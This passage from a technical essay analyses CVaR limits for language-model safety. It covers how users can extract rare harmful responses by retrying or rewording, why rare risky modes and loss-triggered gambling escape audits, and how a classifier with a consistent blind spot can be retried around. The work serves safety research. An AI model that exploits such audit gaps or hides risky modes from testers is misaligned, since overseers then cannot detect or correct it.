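Harm can also add up over many sessions, each of which starts with an empty record. Imagine a million sessions a day, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cost of 10. The average daily total is 10,000. What the tail looks like depends on whether the sessions fail independently:

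| How sessions fail | Average daily total | CVaR of the daily total at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10,000 | about 10,650 |
| All together, on one day in a thousand | 10,000 | 200,000 |

If sessions fail independently, the worst days are hardly worse than average, and a shared running total would make little difference. But copies of a model have the same weights, so a single event such as a faulty software update could make them all fail. The early failures would then be a warning to the remaining sessions, but somebody would have to pass it on, because no session's own text contains it.

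Subagents, which Salle and colleagues mention as an alternative to compaction, have the same problem on a smaller scale. Each subagent's context includes only its own costs, so the coordinating program would have to track the total and pass each subagent the amount of the threshold that is left.

### Sampling as a remembered draw

Per-episode randomisation appears to need a coin toss at the start and a place to store the result. A language model needs neither. Suppose an agent should follow policy 1 with probability $w$ and policy 2 otherwise. A single model can produce exactly the same distribution of responses if it chooses each token with probability

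$$w_t\,\pi_1(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) + (1-w_t)\,\pi_2(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

where $w_t$ is the probability, given the tokens so far, that policy 1 wrote them. It starts at $w$ and changes with every token.

For example, let $w$ be 0.3, and suppose policy 1 begins with "Sure" 90% of the time and policy 2 does so 10% of the time. The combined model then begins with "Sure" in 0.27 + 0.07 = 34% of responses. After that token, $w_t$ is 0.27/0.34, or 79%, so the rest of the response mostly follows policy 1. The opening words act as a record of the draw because every later token depends on them. The combined model therefore reproduces the mix defined by Křetínský and Meggendorfer, in which a policy is drawn at the start and remembered. An agent that runs commands keeps this record only while those words stay in its context.

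The randomness also depends on how the operator samples from the model. Suppose each response is a single token, and a model gives a risky response with probability 0.3 and seven different safe responses with probability 0.1 each. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would give the risky response every time. Lowering the sampling temperature has a similar but milder effect. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the probability of the risky response from 30% to 56%. A policy that met its CVaR limit in training could therefore exceed it in deployment without any change to its weights.

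Operators do not always control the sampling temperature. Chen ran six of the seven models at a temperature of 0.7 but had to run GPT-5.4-mini at its default because the provider did not allow changes.

### The optimum with a drift penalty

Without a drift penalty, an agent that only minimises CVaR gains nothing from randomising, as Ni and Lai note. Fine-tuning usually includes such a penalty, and this changes the answer. Let the penalty have weight $\beta$, let $\lambda$ be the multiplier on the CVaR limit, and fix the threshold $b$. Apart from terms that do not depend on the policy, the developer maximises

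$$\mathbb{E}[u(x,y)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad u = r - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(c-b)^+,$$

where $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Now define the policy

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting $u = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$ turns the objective into

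$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log Z(x)] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum, and this policy is random whenever the reference policy is.

In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) derived this form for limits on average safety scores and showed that there is no duality gap if some policy meets the limits with room to spare. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) showed that the average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a developer can find the right multiplier by bisection. Both results also hold for CVaR at a fixed threshold $b$, with $(c-b)^+/\alpha$ in place of the cost. The developer still has to search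 over $b$, and that search may have several local optima.

Adding the drift penalty also determines how often to gamble in the earlier choice between a certain payoff of 5 and a gamble that pays 10 nine times in ten, which the shortfall penalty alone did not. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that chooses each action half the time, a weight of about 9.7 on the expected shortfall makes gambling 30% of the time the unique optimum. This is the most the CVaR limit of 2 allows, and there is no need to construct a mix of two policies.

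However, the same formula gives a nonzero probability to every harmful response that the reference policy could produce. Suppose a response has a reference probability of one in 1,000 and its cost is 10 above the threshold. With $\lambda/\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the penalty multiplies its probability by $e^{-8}$, reducing it to about one in three million. If the response also earns 4 points more reward than the alternatives, the reward cancels the penalty and the probability stays at about one in 1,000.

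Real models only approximate this optimum. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) points out that calculating $Z(x)$ exactly would require summing over every possible response. Chittepu and colleagues apply their adjusted score without retraining, by sampling several complete responses and choosing among them. They describe the token-by-token version as a heuristic.

### Prompts instead of a coin

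A model that never samples can still behave as if it randomised, because the next prompt is unpredictable. To take a risky action 30% of the time, it can take one on 30% of prompts and a safe one on the rest.

Feinberg and Piunovskiy made this precise in *Nonatomic total rewards Markov decision processes with multiple criteria* (2002) for MDPs without atoms, in which no single starting state or next state has a positive probability. In such an MDP, for every randomised policy there is a non-randomised one with the same expected total on every criterion. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018), they extended the result to policies that do not depend on the step number, and traced its one-step version to Dvoretzky and colleagues.

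Only the one-step version fits a language model, with a complete response as a single action, because in the token-by-token process appending a token determines the next state, so every transition has an atom. Once $b$ is fixed, a CVaR limit involves just two expectations, the reward and the excess over the threshold, and a deterministic choice of response for each prompt can match both.

The distribution of prompts has atoms, which are single prompts with positive probability, such as "hello". *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies* (Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau, 2025) shows that with atoms it is enough to mix finitely many deterministic rules. For a single CVaR limit, the model needs to randomise on at most one prompt. If no prompt makes up more than a millionth of traffic, forbidding randomisation therefore lowers the average reward by at most a millionth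 of the largest difference in reward that one response can make.

Letting the prompt decide when the model gambles, instead of a coin toss, has two weaknesses. The theorem covers expected totals but not the drift penalty, which grows when a model puts all its probability on one response. The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution of prompts. A model that tosses a coin gambles 30% of the time whatever users ask, but a model that gambles on certain prompts could gamble every time if users came to send only those prompts.

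### Retries and audits

A developer may not want the randomised optimum. If the safest policy does better than the CVaR limit requires, the optimal agent behaves worse than that policy in some episodes to gain reward, until it only just meets the limit. In the gambling example, three users in ten get an action that would fail the limit if every user got it.

A user who wants the harmful response can exploit this by trying again. If each try succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is

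$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

With a cost of 0 or 1 and $\alpha = 0.05$, the CVaR of a single response is 0.02. If the developer instead treats the whole series of tries as one episode, with a cost of 1 if any try succeeds, the CVaR is 1. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 tries below 1%, each try must succeed no more than about once in 100,000.

A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt gains nothing. But rewording it can produce a different answer, and Angell and colleagues found that the new answer can be much better.

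Randomisation also affects how many tests auditors need. If the model enters a risky mode with probability $w$, the chance that $n$ tests all miss it is $(1-w)^n$. This falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/w$, so auditors need about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding a mode that appears once in 1,000 episodes. If the mode causes visible harm only one time in ten, they need about 30,000 tests for the same chance of seeing the harm.

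A deterministic model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 is as hard to catch with randomly chosen prompts as a randomised agent that misbehaves at the same rate. Once the deterministic model has been caught, though, an auditor can reproduce the failure by sending the same prompt again. A developer could make a randomised agent's failures reproducible too by recording the random numbers behind each response. An explicit switch between two policies would be better still, because an auditor could force the agent into the risky mode and test it directly. An agent has no such switch if the mix exists only in its token probabilities.

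Memory also makes audits harder. The best agent in the safe/gamble example gambles only after a loss, so tests that all start with no earlier loss would never show it gambling.

### Changing the limit

One reply is that the developer simply chose the wrong limit, and that a stricter one would remove the unwanted behaviour. In the gambling example, where the worst outcomes are the lowest payoffs, the required CVaR can be raised from 2 towards 5, which is the most that any policy achieves:

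| Required CVaR | Probability of gambling | Average payoff | Tests to see a gamble with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 29 |
| 4.9 | 0.01 | 5.04 | 299 |
| 4.99 | 0.001 | 5.004 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | – |

A stricter limit reduces harm by making the gamble rarer, but this also makes the gamble harder for an auditor to find, and the agent still randomises at every level below the maximum. With a drift penalty, a stricter limit raises $\lambda$ and lowers the probability of a harmful response, but never to zero.

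A separate CVaR limit on each prompt would prevent good results on some prompts from offsetting a bad result on another. The per-prompt objective of Liu and colleagues allows this offsetting because it averages CVaR over prompts. With a yes-or-no cost, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a CVaR limit of 0.2, an overall limit allows a model to respond harmfully every time to 1% of prompts. A per-prompt limit rules that out, which protects the users who send those prompts.

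The per-prompt limit still allows a 1% chance of harm on every prompt, so a user who tries 100 times could have a 63% chance of getting a harmful response at least once. The limit also makes randomisation more important, because variety among prompts can no longer substitute for it. A deterministic model would have to be harmless on every prompt, while a randomised one could cause harm up to 1% of the time on each. Limiting expected cost at every step doesn't help either. The method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* does this, and its optimum has the same exponential form.

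Only a ceiling on the cost of every response removes the risky mode. The best policy is then the usual exponential one, restricted to responses below the ceiling. It still samples, but retrying cannot produce a response above the ceiling. Dai and colleagues started from this requirement in Safe RLHF, then settled for a limit on the average cost.

A developer can approximate the ceiling by checking each response before the user sees it. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful responses and its misses are random, a success rate of one in 1,000 per try falls to one in 10,000. The chance that at least one of a thousand tries succeeds then falls from 63% to about 10%. But if the classifier consistently misses one kind of harm, a user who discovers it can retry as if there were no check.
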